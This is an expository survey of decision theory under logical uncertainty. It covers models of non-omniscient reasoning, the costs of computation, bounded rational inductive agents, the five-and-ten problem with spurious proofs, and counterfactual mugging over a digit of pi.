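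Thinking changes the table. When the agent attends to new sentences, some logical facts about them become obvious, and every row takes these facts as certain from then on. Suppose Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

Watson first attends to "S" and "¬W" and recognizes when "S & ¬W" is true. He then attends to that compound together with "S" and sees that the left half of the sentence is true exactly when "S" is. Next, he works out that the right half requires W but rules out W and S together. The whole sentence is therefore a contradiction, so its probability falls to 0 in every row and he declines.

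Watson can accept the bet, reject it, or first think about whether the sentence is true. If his initial credence in the sentence is 0.3, accepting is worth £25. Learning the answer first would be worth £28.50, because he would pay only for a winning bet, so thinking it through is worth up to £3.50 of effort. Elga and Rayo also apply expected utility to each step of his thinking. Watson could attend to a part of the sentence he hasn't examined, to one he has, or to a happy childhood memory. The unexamined part is the best choice if he thinks it likely to give him a new insight and cares enough about the money.

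Elga and Rayo intend the choice rule as a standard that a theorist applies from outside. Watson could hardly follow it himself, because he would have to judge the value of attending to sentences he doesn't yet have in mind.

### Omniscience inside one row

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that logical omniscience returns within each fragment of the agent's mind. Suppose an agent knows some premises in one fragment and also knows modus ponens there as a general rule, so that in every world of the fragment, any sentence that follows from true sentences by this rule is true. The agent then knows, in that fragment, everything derivable from the premises by modus ponens and any other rules it knows in this way. A first-year logic student knows several such rules, and even two premises and a few rules can lead to theorems that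 no student would recognize.

One defence is to scatter the premises and rules across so many fragments that none contains enough for a derivation. Bjerring and Tang reply that we would then have no reason to expect the agent to make even easy inferences. Another defence is that the agent knows the general rule but fails to recognize a particular case of it. They find this hard to believe of someone who understands both premises. Elga and Rayo could also say that the conclusion isn't salient, but Bjerring and Tang see no reason why an agent attending to *A*, *B* and the rule for "and" should fail to notice "*B* and (*A* and *B*)".

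The defence based on salience seems stronger than Elga and Rayo allow. They assume that only finitely many sentences are salient in any condition. When *A* and *B* are salient, local coherence constrains the probability of "*A* and *B*", but it constrains that of "*B* and (*A* and *B*)" only if "*A* and *B*" is salient too. If salience always spread from sentences to their compounds, anyone attending to two sentences would be attending to infinitely many. So salience has to stop spreading somewhere, even if the stopping point is a little arbitrary.

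General rules are more difficult. Elga and Rayo hold that belief and knowledge depend on the whole table, through the behaviour it predicts. A student could then know modus ponens even if no single row gives the general rule a probability of 1. But Bjerring and Tang's objection succeeds when a student is offered two bets at once, one that "and", "or" and "not" always work as the textbook describes, and one on a long tautology made from these words. The student might happily take the first and hesitate over the second. No single row can represent this, because the tautology is true in every world where the three words work as described, so its probability must be at least as high as that of the general claim.

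Schwarz thinks that the real failure is in retrieving and combining information. He describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. For a two-digit number with digits *a* and *b*, the reason is that

10*a* + *b* = 9*a* + (*a* + *b*),

and 9*a* is always divisible by 3. She already knew everything he told her, but not in a form she could use. On Schwarz's view, people store information in various formats and often need it in another. They may find the conversion too hard, or fail to find the relevant item at all. Fragmentation describes the result without explaining it.

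Elga and Rayo's account of thinking also conflicts with Schwarz's observation that people can often put together two or three facts but not seven or eight. Once Watson has attended to eight logical facts in turn, every row contains all eight and therefore everything that follows from them. Elga and Rayo say that their model assumes a perfect memory for simplicity, and that a better model would probably not update every row. One could then keep the facts in separate rows until the agent manages to combine them, but the table would be much longer and could become a mere list of what the agent does in each situation. Elga and Rayo also expect what ordinary people find obvious to be too messy for a concise mathematical description, and Schwarz doubts that a simple, systematic account exists at this level. The problem is less serious when Watson is deciding whether to think, since he only needs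 a rough idea of how often a minute's thought helps him and doesn't need to know how his memory works.

### Impossible states inferred from choices

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, starts from an agent's choices and looks for states of the world that would explain them. In his example, an agent chooses between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, an agent that takes the $100 is treating an empty box as possible, although no logically consistent state of the world contains one.

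Lipman sees several problems with simply adding inconsistent states at the outset. Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every possible bet on the states. If each of the first 10,000 digits might have any value, there are at least 100,000 states, so an agent meant to have limited abilities must compare an enormous number of bets. The agent would also need sensible preferences after learning contradictory information, such as that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*.

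Lipman instead takes as data how the agent ranks ordinary bets after receiving each consistent set of information, and derives the impossible states as follows:

1. Compare sets of information that are logically equivalent. If the agent ranks bets differently after receiving them, it has not recognized the equivalence.
2. Count a set *I* as at least as informative as a set *J* if the agent recognizes the two as equivalent, or recognizes that adding *J* to *I* changes nothing.
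3. Add states until *I* is at least as informative as *J* exactly when *J* holds in every state where *I* holds.
4. Choose probabilities, utilities and payoffs in the added states so that expected utility reproduces the agent's rankings.

For example, suppose an agent can buy a ticket that pays if a certain number is divisible by 3. It buys the ticket when told that the number is divisible by 3, but not when told that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The construction then adds a state in which the digits add up to a multiple of 3 but the number is not divisible by 3, and the ticket can pay nothing in that state.

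Lipman proves that such a representation requires three things. First, a utility function must be able to represent the agent's ranking after any information that leaves the agent with some preference between bets. Second, the relation "at least as informative as" must be transitive. Third, *I* must be at least as informative as *J* exactly when it is at least as informative as each sentence in *J*. These conditions are also sufficient if the language contains at least one contradiction. If it doesn't, they are sufficient when combined with an extra condition on how the agent values payoffs. The framework also assumes finitely many consistent states and finitely many different rankings for the agent.

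Lipman points out that transitivity excludes an agent with a fixed amount of time to reason. An agent limited to ten applications of modus ponens can get from *p*₁ to *p*₁₁, and from *p*₁₁ to *p*₂₁ if it starts there, but not from *p*₁ to *p*₂₁. The condition about separate sentences excludes an agent that can draw either of two conclusions from its information but not both together. The theorem therefore covers agents that consistently miss certain logical connections, but excludes many that run out of time.

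Lipman's model also doesn't determine what the agent should compute. The rankings describe the agent after it has finished thinking, and more than one set of impossible states can fit them. Lipman suggests inferring how much effort thinking takes from how the states change with the available options. If more money depends on the answer, the agent should think harder and recognize more equivalences. He leaves this extension to later work.

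### Choosing an algorithm and paying for it

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, include the cost from the start. Their agent chooses an algorithm, which then chooses the action. The value of an algorithm *M* is

Σₛ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *M*(*s*), *C*(*M*, *s*)),

where *s* runs over the states, *M*(*s*) is the action the algorithm produces, *C*(*M*, *s*) is its cost and *u* is the utility of the result. (Their full version also includes the input the algorithm receives.) The cost can reflect running time, memory, the size of the program or how hard it is to find.

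*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a player who must say whether a large odd number is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and giving up earns $1. With confidence *q* in an answer, guessing is worth 2*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*) dollars, so it beats giving up only if *q* is above about 0.999. A reliable calculation is worth $1 more than giving up, so the player should run it only if it costs less than $1. Standard game theory treats computation as free, so it recommends calculating the answer no matter how long the number is.

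Penalizing running time does not by itself remove logical omniscience. For the digit of pi, one very short program prints "even" and another prints "odd", so one of them gives the right answer in almost no time. An agent that knew the value of every program would pick that one without calculating the digit. Halpern and Pass avoid this by including impossible states, as Lipman does. In some of these states, a program's wrong answer counts as correct, so the agent can give each short program a 0.5 chance of being right. The agent can also be mistaken about how long a program will run.

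The framework can assign a value to information that makes a problem easier to solve without bearing on its answer. In another example, a safe contains a number from 1 to 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 give no information about the number, so they are worth nothing by the usual calculation. But an agent with time to try 2^20 combinations is certain to open the safe if it knows those digits, compared with a chance of about one in a million if it doesn't. The digits are therefore worth almost $1,000,000.

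Halpern and Pass also use costs to explain familiar biases. If reading each piece of evidence takes effort, an agent will eventually stop reading, so early evidence counts for more. Two people who start with slightly different opinions can read the same evidence and stop at opposite conclusions. These explanations are plausible, but they depend on the chosen costs, and Halpern and Pass say that the framework does not restrict behaviour until someone specifies them. Testing such an explanation would require measuring the costs independently.

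In games, penalizing computation can remove the standard guarantee that a Nash equilibrium exists. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has one, in which both players choose at random. Halpern and Pass score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, then subtract 2 for a random strategy and 1 for a fixed one. Some fixed choice then does better than a random strategy, whatever the opponent does. But if both players make fixed choices, at least one of them can gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria do exist under certain natural conditions, such as when randomizing carries no extra penalty.

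### Thinking about how long to think

The value of a computation may itself be hard to work out. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes this difficulty as a series of decision problems. In *D*₀, the agent chooses among ordinary actions. *D*₁ adds ways of deliberating about these actions, *D*₂ adds ways of choosing how to deliberate, and so on.

Suppose the fee for computing in the digit bet is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and the agent can pay 0.2 to find out which.

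| Problem | Option | Expected value at credence 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *D*₀ | Buy at once | 1 |
| *D*₁ | Compute, whatever the fee | 0 |
| *D*₂ | Find out the fee, then compute if it is 1 and buy at once if it is 5 | 1.3 |

If the agent considers only *D*₀ and *D*₁, it should buy at once. If it also considers *D*₂, it does better to find out the fee first. But it may be unsure what finding out will cost or how reliable the answer will be, and it could investigate those questions too, with no obvious level at which to stop.

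Halpern and Pass model an agent that chooses an algorithm, but they don't count the effort of working out which algorithm is best. They say that this suits agents with enough experience to know how the algorithms behave. A player who has tested many numbers for primality may have that experience, but someone facing an unfamiliar problem does not.

Lipman's 1991 paper continues the series to its end. He considers an operation that takes a set of options, identifies the agent's uncertainty about them and adds every way the agent could resolve it. He proves that there is always a fixed point, a set of options that this operation leaves unchanged, although *D*₁, *D*₂, *D*₃ and so on may not lead to it even after infinitely many steps. Lipman can then combine all of these problems into a further one and continue from there, forming a transfinite sequence. At the fixed point, the model already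 includes every way of thinking further, so the only remaining assumption is that the agent chooses what seems best to it.

The agent does not have to think through this sequence. For Lipman, the regress is a problem for the theorist trying to describe the agent's options completely. His result answers the charge that it is inconsistent to explain limited rationality by an optimal choice of procedure, but it gives the agent no advice. Thorstad objects that the higher problems quickly become more demanding to solve and less useful, so the limit of the sequence has little to do with a bounded agent's situation.

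Another approach looks for a level above which further deliberation always leads to the same action. According to Thorstad, Mongin finds in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* that this works only if the agent's procedure returns the same action in every state of the world. Such a procedure ignores evidence, so it is rarely sensible.

Thorstad also criticizes both approaches for judging an action by the deliberation that produced it. His example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A sensible policy for when to trust quick answers will allow some mistakes, because checking every answer would take too much effort. It can therefore be rational to follow the policy even when the resulting answer is irrational.

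Russell and Wefald accept an imperfect choice of computations so that choosing takes little computation itself. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that they consider finding the best sequence of computations intractable. It adds that perfect metareasoning (reasoning about which computations to do) can leave an agent worse off than none, since the agent may reach the same decision after more computation. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald therefore value each computation as if it were the last before the agent acts. Their program for the board game Othello used this shortcut to choose which positions to examine. It soundly beat a program based on alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions, so the advantage came from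 the choice of which positions to examine.

Russell and Wefald also show that the shortcut fails in general. Suppose a ticket on the same terms pays if two distant digits of pi are both even or both odd, and each digit costs 0.5 to compute. Computing one digit leaves the agent's credence at 0.5, so it appears worthless. Computing both is worth 2 and costs 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead computes neither and buys at once, for an expected gain of 1. Computing both digits first would have given it an expected gain of 2 after computing costs. Looking two steps ahead solves this case but fails in the same way when a ticket depends on three digits.

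Elga and Rayo acknowledge the regress too, and say that at some point an agent must choose without weighing the pros and cons of how it came to choose. In the digit bet, the stakes limit how much the agent can lose by deliberating badly. At a credence of 0.5, knowing the digit is worth only 2 more than buying at once, so the expected cost of all its thinking, including thinking about whether to think, should stay below 2. If checking the fee costs 0.2, a habit of checking it once and then deciding can waste at most 0.2 compared with deciding without the check. For small and familiar bets, such a habit may be better than trying to find the best amount of thought.

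## Learning which estimates to act on

An agent that makes many similar choices can judge its habits by their results, even if it can't work out in advance how much thought each choice deserves. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, base a theory of rational choice on this idea. In each round *t*, their agent picks one option from a finite set and receives a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that such a fact exists. The agent aims only for the current round's reward.

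### Estimates and promises

Along with its choice, the agent gives an estimate *e*ₜ of the reward it will receive. A hypothesis is a procedure that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward *h*ₜ for choosing it. The agent considers a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. A bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) is an agent that doesn't overestimate its rewards on average and covers every hypothesis on its list.

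The average overestimate after *n* rounds is

[(*e*₁ − *r*₁) + … + (*e*ₙ − *r*ₙ)] / *n*.

For every ε above 0, this must eventually fall below ε and stay there. The agent may underestimate by any amount. This requirement alone doesn't constrain the agent's choices, since an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses.

Coverage connects the estimates to the hypotheses. The agent rejects a hypothesis in round *t* if *h*ₜ is greater than *e*ₜ. It tests a hypothesis by choosing the option that the hypothesis recommends, although it need not count every such round as a test. The hypothesis's record is the sum of *r*ₜ − *h*ₜ over the tests so far. The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the record tends to −∞ along the rounds in which it rejects the hypothesis. Each test can lower the record by at most 1, so to cover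 a hypothesis that it keeps rejecting, the agent must keep testing it, and *r*ₜ must keep falling below *h*ₜ in those tests.

Without promises, a poor choice of test rounds could mislead the agent. Suppose that each option is a number equal to its reward, and that rounds alternate between a low pair, 0.2 and 0.4, and a high pair, 0.6 and 0.9. One policy always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the larger number. If the agent tests the first policy only on low pairs and the second only on high pairs, it sees average rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, so it prefers the worse policy. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this by comparing each reward with the promise for that same round. If a hypothesis promises 0.9 for taking the larger number of a high pair, the reward matches the promise in every test, so the agent can't go on rejecting the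 hypothesis.

### An auction among hypotheses

To construct a BRIA, Oesterheld and colleagues give each hypothesis an account of virtual money, which starts at 0. Each round has four steps:

1. Every hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole balance if that is smaller.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and takes the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
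4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance.

Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to infinity over time, while the total allowance across all hypotheses, averaged over rounds, must tend to 0. In the paper's example, hypothesis *i* receives 1/(*ni*²) in round *n*.

No hypothesis bids more than it has, so no balance falls below 0. The winning bids can therefore exceed the rewards by no more than the total allowance, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, then each time the hypothesis promised more than the winning bid but had too small a balance to cover its promise. Since its total allowance grows without limit, it must have lost an unlimited amount in the rounds it won, which are its tests.

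The allowance also affects how fast the agent learns. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld says this speed depends mainly on how soon a good hypothesis gets money and how much money goes to bad ones. The table compares the example with a more generous schedule that also meets both conditions. The waiting times are for a hypothesis that has not yet won a round.

| Allowance for hypothesis *i* in round *n* | Fifth hypothesis can bid 0.6 after about | Tenth hypothesis can bid 0.6 after about | Highest possible average overestimate over 1,000 rounds |
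| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/(*ni*²) | 1.8 million rounds | 6 × 10^25 rounds | 0.012 |
| 1/(√*n* × *i*²) | 70 rounds | 940 rounds | 0.10 |

Even on the generous schedule, the thousandth hypothesis has to wait about 90 billion rounds, so a long list of programs is of little use unless the good ones come early.

Running the auction takes little computation beyond what the hypotheses themselves need. If each hypothesis takes at most some constant multiple of *g*(*t*) steps in round *t*, the agent can run in about *g*(*t*) × *q*(*t*) steps, where *q* grows without limit but as slowly as one likes. It starts with a few hypotheses and adds the others gradually.

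The extra factor is unavoidable if the list contains every hypothesis within the time limit. If the agent also ran within that limit, one hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. Whenever the agent had more than one option and an estimate below 1, it would reject this hypothesis. But it could never test the hypothesis, because it would never choose the recommended option.

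### A sure 0.6 against a digit of pi

Suppose that in each round *t* the agent can choose between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the digit of pi at position 10^*t* is even and 0 if it is odd. Half of these digits are even, and neither the agent nor any hypothesis can predict them better than chance in the time available.

A safe hypothesis always recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. It keeps its promise exactly, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.6. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.6 in the long run. If it takes the bet in a fraction *f* of the rounds, its average reward is about

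0.6(1 − *f*) + 0.5*f* = 0.6 − 0.1*f*,

so *f* must tend to 0. The agent settles on the sure option.

The agent may still take the bet occasionally, for example if a bold hypothesis always recommends it and promises 0.9. Suppose the auction uses the 1/(*ni*²) allowance, the safe hypothesis is number 1, the bold one is number 2, and the safe one wins ties. The safe hypothesis can bid 0.6 from round 2 onwards, so the bold one must then pay more than 0.6 for each win. If the digits behave like fair coin tosses, each win earns it 0.5 on average. It can cover these losses only from its allowance, which adds up to 1.87 over 1,000 rounds and 3.60 over a million, so on average it wins at most 19 of the first 1,000 rounds and at most 36 of the first million.

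If the sure option paid 0.4, the agent would settle on the bet instead. A hypothesis that recommended the bet and promised slightly less than 0.5 would have a rising record, so the agent could not keep rejecting it.

Now suppose the bet is on the digit at position *t*, which a program can calculate in time polynomial in *t*, and that the hypotheses' time limit allows this. One hypothesis calculates the digit. If the digit is even, it recommends the bet and promises 1, and if the digit is odd, it recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. Following its recommendations always yields the promised reward, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as its promises. The agent's average reward rises to 0.8, and it takes the bet in nearly every round with an even digit. A hypothesis that could calculate the digit only in every tenth round could promise 0 in the others, and would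 raise the average reward to 0.62.

The agent loses no reward by making these calculations, because the theory doesn't deduct anything for running hypotheses. To include a fee, a designer can make "pay the fee, compute, then choose" one of the options. In the original digit bet with a fee of 1, this option is worth more on average than buying at once. A BRIA that faced a new digit in every round, with the payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, would learn to pay the fee.

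### Guaranteed and random-looking rewards

The argument about the safe hypothesis is a special case of a theorem. Suppose that in each round a program within the hypotheses' time limit can identify an option and a number *L*ₜ such that choosing the option gives a reward of at least *L*ₜ. Then, in the long run, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of the *L*ₜ. A swindler therefore can't keep taking money from a BRIA that always has the option to walk away.

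The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the agent's own program, because it concerns only the reward an option gives when the agent chooses it. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice and both rewards, so it would always prefer the option it wasn't going to choose, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns to choose the first option in nearly every round, since the other gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

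Another theorem covers rewards that merely look random. An option's rewards look random with means μ₁, μ₂ and so on if, for any infinite selection of rounds that a program can make in advance, the average gap between reward and mean tends to 0. If the hypotheses can calculate these means, a BRIA's average reward in the long run is at least the average of the means. The rewards must look random to any program with the agent's time limit, which is slightly longer than the hypotheses' limit. Otherwise, an agent that could predict the digits might use only the rounds with odd digits to test a hypothesis that favours the bet, and so reject it unfairly.

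Computer scientists who study repeated choice usually ask for low regret instead, meaning that no available adviser would have earned much more over the same rounds. This comparison assumes that each option's reward would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case where this assumption leads to a bad result. An agent chooses option *a* with probability *p*. Option *a* gives a reward of 1/4 + *p*/2, and option *b* gives *p*/4 more than that. Always choosing *a* earns 3/4 per round but leaves a regret of 1/4, because *b* would have given 1. Always choosing *b* leaves no regret but earns only 1/4, so minimizing regret also minimizes the reward. A BRIA that doesn't randomize learns to choose *a* in nearly every round.

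### Two BRIAs in a game

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other, each treating every round as an ordinary decision. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 0.3, so by the theorem on guaranteed rewards, each BRIA averages at least 0.3 in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if a pattern of joint play gives each player more than that player can guarantee with a fixed choice, some pair of BRIAs settles arbitrarily close to it. Permanent cooperation meets this condition because it gives each player 0.6.

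The proof constructs the two agents together. For example, both might cooperate in 95% of rounds and always estimate 0.5. They use the remaining rounds for tests, and whenever one agent tests a hypothesis, the other defects. A hypothesis that promises 1 for defecting then receives only 0.3. A hypothesis that promises 0.55 for cooperating, which is less than cooperation yields in ordinary rounds, receives 0 in its tests, so the agents reject it too. Both agents satisfy the definition even though they test hypotheses in very unrepresentative conditions. The theorem therefore establishes that BRIAs can cooperate, but gives little reason to expect that they will.

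Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA playing against an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because it gets a higher reward when both cooperate than when both defect. Cooperation can break down if the hypotheses in one agent start acting independently of those in the other, for instance by randomizing. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

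### What tests can cost

Oesterheld explains in the interview that learning to decide is harder than learning to predict. A person can check a prediction without acting on it, but someone who ignores advice to exercise more never finds out whether the advice was good. A BRIA must occasionally follow a hypothesis that has done terribly, in case its failures were bad luck.

The definition can require an agent to test a hypothesis even when a single test does permanent damage. Suppose one option is a button that gives a reward of 0 and makes every later reward 0 too, and a hypothesis always recommends pressing it and promises a reward of 1. An agent whose average reward stays well below 1 can't keep its estimates at 1 without overestimating, so it must reject this hypothesis infinitely often. Coverage then requires it to press the button, since nothing else can give the hypothesis a bad record.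 Afterwards the agent can still meet both requirements by letting its estimates fall to 0.

The theory also does little to constrain any single choice. Both requirements concern the long run, so a BRIA remains a BRIA if its choices and estimates are changed in any finite number of rounds, provided that later rounds stay the same. If the ticket on the ten-billionth digit is the only one the agent is ever offered, the theory permits any action. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limit and say that no theory could determine in practice what odds people should accept on an open conjecture.

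Delayed consequences cause a further problem. If a blue box gives a high reward now but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 rounds, a BRIA learns to take it. Oesterheld suggests that hypotheses could instead promise a discounted total of future rewards, and that the auction could pay the winner as those rewards arrive. But a hypothesis with a good plan for the next 100 rounds would have to bid less for it, because another hypothesis could outbid it halfway through and choose badly.

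### How the demands compare with logical induction

A logical inductor can try out a new trader by giving it very little money, so that it hardly affects the prices. If the trader is good, its winnings will eventually give it more influence. An auction for decisions has no equivalent of a tiny trade, because the agent either follows a recommendation or doesn't.

As a result, BRIAs converge in a weaker sense than logical inductors. For digits that look random, a logical inductor's price for "the digit is even" tends to one half. A BRIA that had to price the same claim each round could choose one half in nearly all rounds, but Oesterheld points out that it would also choose every other answer infinitely often.

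A BRIA's estimates are also less closely related to one another than a logical inductor's prices, which come to respect the logical relations between sentences. A BRIA gives only one estimate per round, for the option it chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified definition of a BRIA could imply similar coherence.

In return, the computation is much simpler. The auction only has to find the highest bid, while the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has to search for a whole list of prices. They don't specify a running time, since the running time depends on the order in which one lists the traders and the possible prices.

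An agent could instead use a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. But the agent doesn't observe the results of actions it doesn't take, an obstacle Garrabrant describes in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). It can therefore keep avoiding a good action because of a low estimate that it never checks. Coverage prevents this if the list includes a hypothesis that recommends the neglected action and promises the reward that action actually yields, because the agent can't keep rejecting that hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could also build a BRIA from a logical inductor that sometimes acts at random. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* combines the theories of logical inductors and BRIAs to weaken an assumption of logical omniscience in a theorem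 about self-modification.

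## Agents uncertain about their own decisions

To compare its options, an agent has to estimate what would happen if it took each one, including those it ends up rejecting. If the agent is a program that can read its own code, which option it will take is a mathematical question, like the parity of a digit of pi. A logically omniscient agent would already know the answer and have credence 0 in taking any rejected option, so calculating that option's expected utility conditional on taking it would mean dividing 0 by 0. An agent that doesn't yet know its choice avoids this division, but it can still reach absurd conclusions about the options it rejects.

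### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Let *A* be the agent's program, which outputs 5 or 10, and let *U* be a program for the world, which outputs the amount the agent receives. *U* simply repeats the output of *A*. The agent knows both programs and searches through proofs, up to some large limit, for a sentence of this form:

"If *A* outputs 5, then *U* outputs *x*, and if *A* outputs 10, then *U* outputs *y*."

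If the agent finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though the design looks safe.

The reason is Löb's theorem. If a proof system such as Peano arithmetic proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*", it also proves *P*. Let *P* be the sentence "if *A* outputs 5, then *U* outputs 5, and if *A* outputs 10, then *U* outputs 0".

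1. Suppose *P* is provable. The agent's search finds this proof, or another with *x* greater than *y*, so *A* outputs 5.
2. *U* then outputs 5, which makes the first half of *P* true.
3. The second half is also true, because *A* does not output 10, and in standard logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The proof system can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves *P*.
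5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the money would pay nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Researchers call such a proof spurious.

Limiting the agent's resources does not necessarily help, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed. The agent would take the $10 if it searched for proofs in favour of the $10 and took the $5 by default, but a designer who knew which default to choose would not need the agent to make the decision.

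Another idea is to look for the shortest proofs about each option first. This works here because proving that *U* repeats the output of *A* takes very few steps. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) explains how it can fail. If *U* runs a long calculation before paying out the $10, a genuine proof about the $10 has to work through the whole calculation. The spurious proof doesn't, so it stays about as short as before.

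The agent needs a logical counterfactual, an account of what would follow if some false mathematical sentence, such as "*A* outputs 10", were true. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, name two promising routes to a better decision theory, logical counterfactuals and choosing whole policies instead of single actions. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which reports on a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one attempt at logical counterfactuals. It considers picking a random valid proof that "*A* outputs 10" implies some particular payoff, with short proofs more likely than long ones. The agent's credence that taking the $10 would pay $10 is the chance that the proof picked gives a payoff of $10. This favours genuine proofs when they are short, but a long calculation inside *U* would presumably shift the weight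 towards spurious ones.

### Actions the agent never takes

The problem remains when the agent uses the prices of a logical inductor, the market in sentences described earlier, instead of proofs. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that chooses between the $5 and the $10 every day, with utilities of 0.5 and 1. It takes the $5 if the market's expected utility is higher given the $5 than given the $10, and otherwise takes the $10.

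Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that taking the $5 gives 0.5, which is correct, and that taking the $10 gives about 0. The second bet is void unless the agent takes the $10. The agent looks at the prices and takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. Garrabrant concludes that for some logical inductors, this agent settles on the $5 forever.

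An inductor that gives every proved sentence a price of 1 would partly fix the problem in this example. "If the agent takes the $10, its utility is 1" has a short proof, so the inductor would not accept the trader's valuation. But an agent often has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience, and then no such proof exists.

The usual remedy is exploration. The agent takes an action whenever the market's price for a bet that it will do so falls below some small number ε. It then tries every action occasionally, at times the market cannot predict, so the misleading bets lose money. As a result, the agent takes the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of rounds.

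An obvious problem with exploration is that a single bad action could be disastrous. Garrabrant thinks a more serious problem is that taking an action unpredictably can have different consequences from taking it predictably. Suppose the agent receives the amount it takes, plus $100 times the market's price for the claim that it will take the $5. If it reliably took the $5, it would receive about $105 each day. But the day's price is already fixed when the agent explores, so taking the $10 always seems to pay $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10, the price falls to nearly 0, and it receives little more than $10 each day.

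### A mugging over a digit of pi

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns facts the agent has already worked out. The standard example is a logical version of a problem called counterfactual mugging. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) bases this version on the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An honest predictor that is very good at working out what others will do calculates the digit. If it is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been even.

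| Policy | Digit odd | Digit even | Expected value at credence 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay when asked | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *q* is the agent's credence that the digit is even, the policy of paying is worth

10,000(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10,000 − 10,100*q*,

which is positive as long as *q* is below about 0.99. The digit is in fact 8. An agent that knows this has *q* = 1, and paying simply costs it $100.

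An agent is updateless about a fact if it follows the policy that looked best before it learned that fact. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), agents should choose this way in general. An agent that is updateless about the digit pays the $100, while an agent that uses everything it knows refuses.

An updateless agent can still act on what it learns. Its policy can specify different actions for different discoveries, and only the credences used to compare policies stay fixed. For the ordinary digit ticket from the start of the report, the early credence of 0.5 favours the policy "compute the digit, then buy only if it is even" whenever the fee is below 2. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes this combination as a goal, with an agent that pays in the mugging but still calculates the digit when someone offers it a straightforward bet.

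### Whether to pay

The main argument for paying concerns agents that build or modify other agents. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes an AI that has to write a program to face the mugging in its place. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi will accept, so it writes a program that pays. If the AI itself would refuse to pay after calculating the digit, it has a reason to rewrite itself before doing the calculation.

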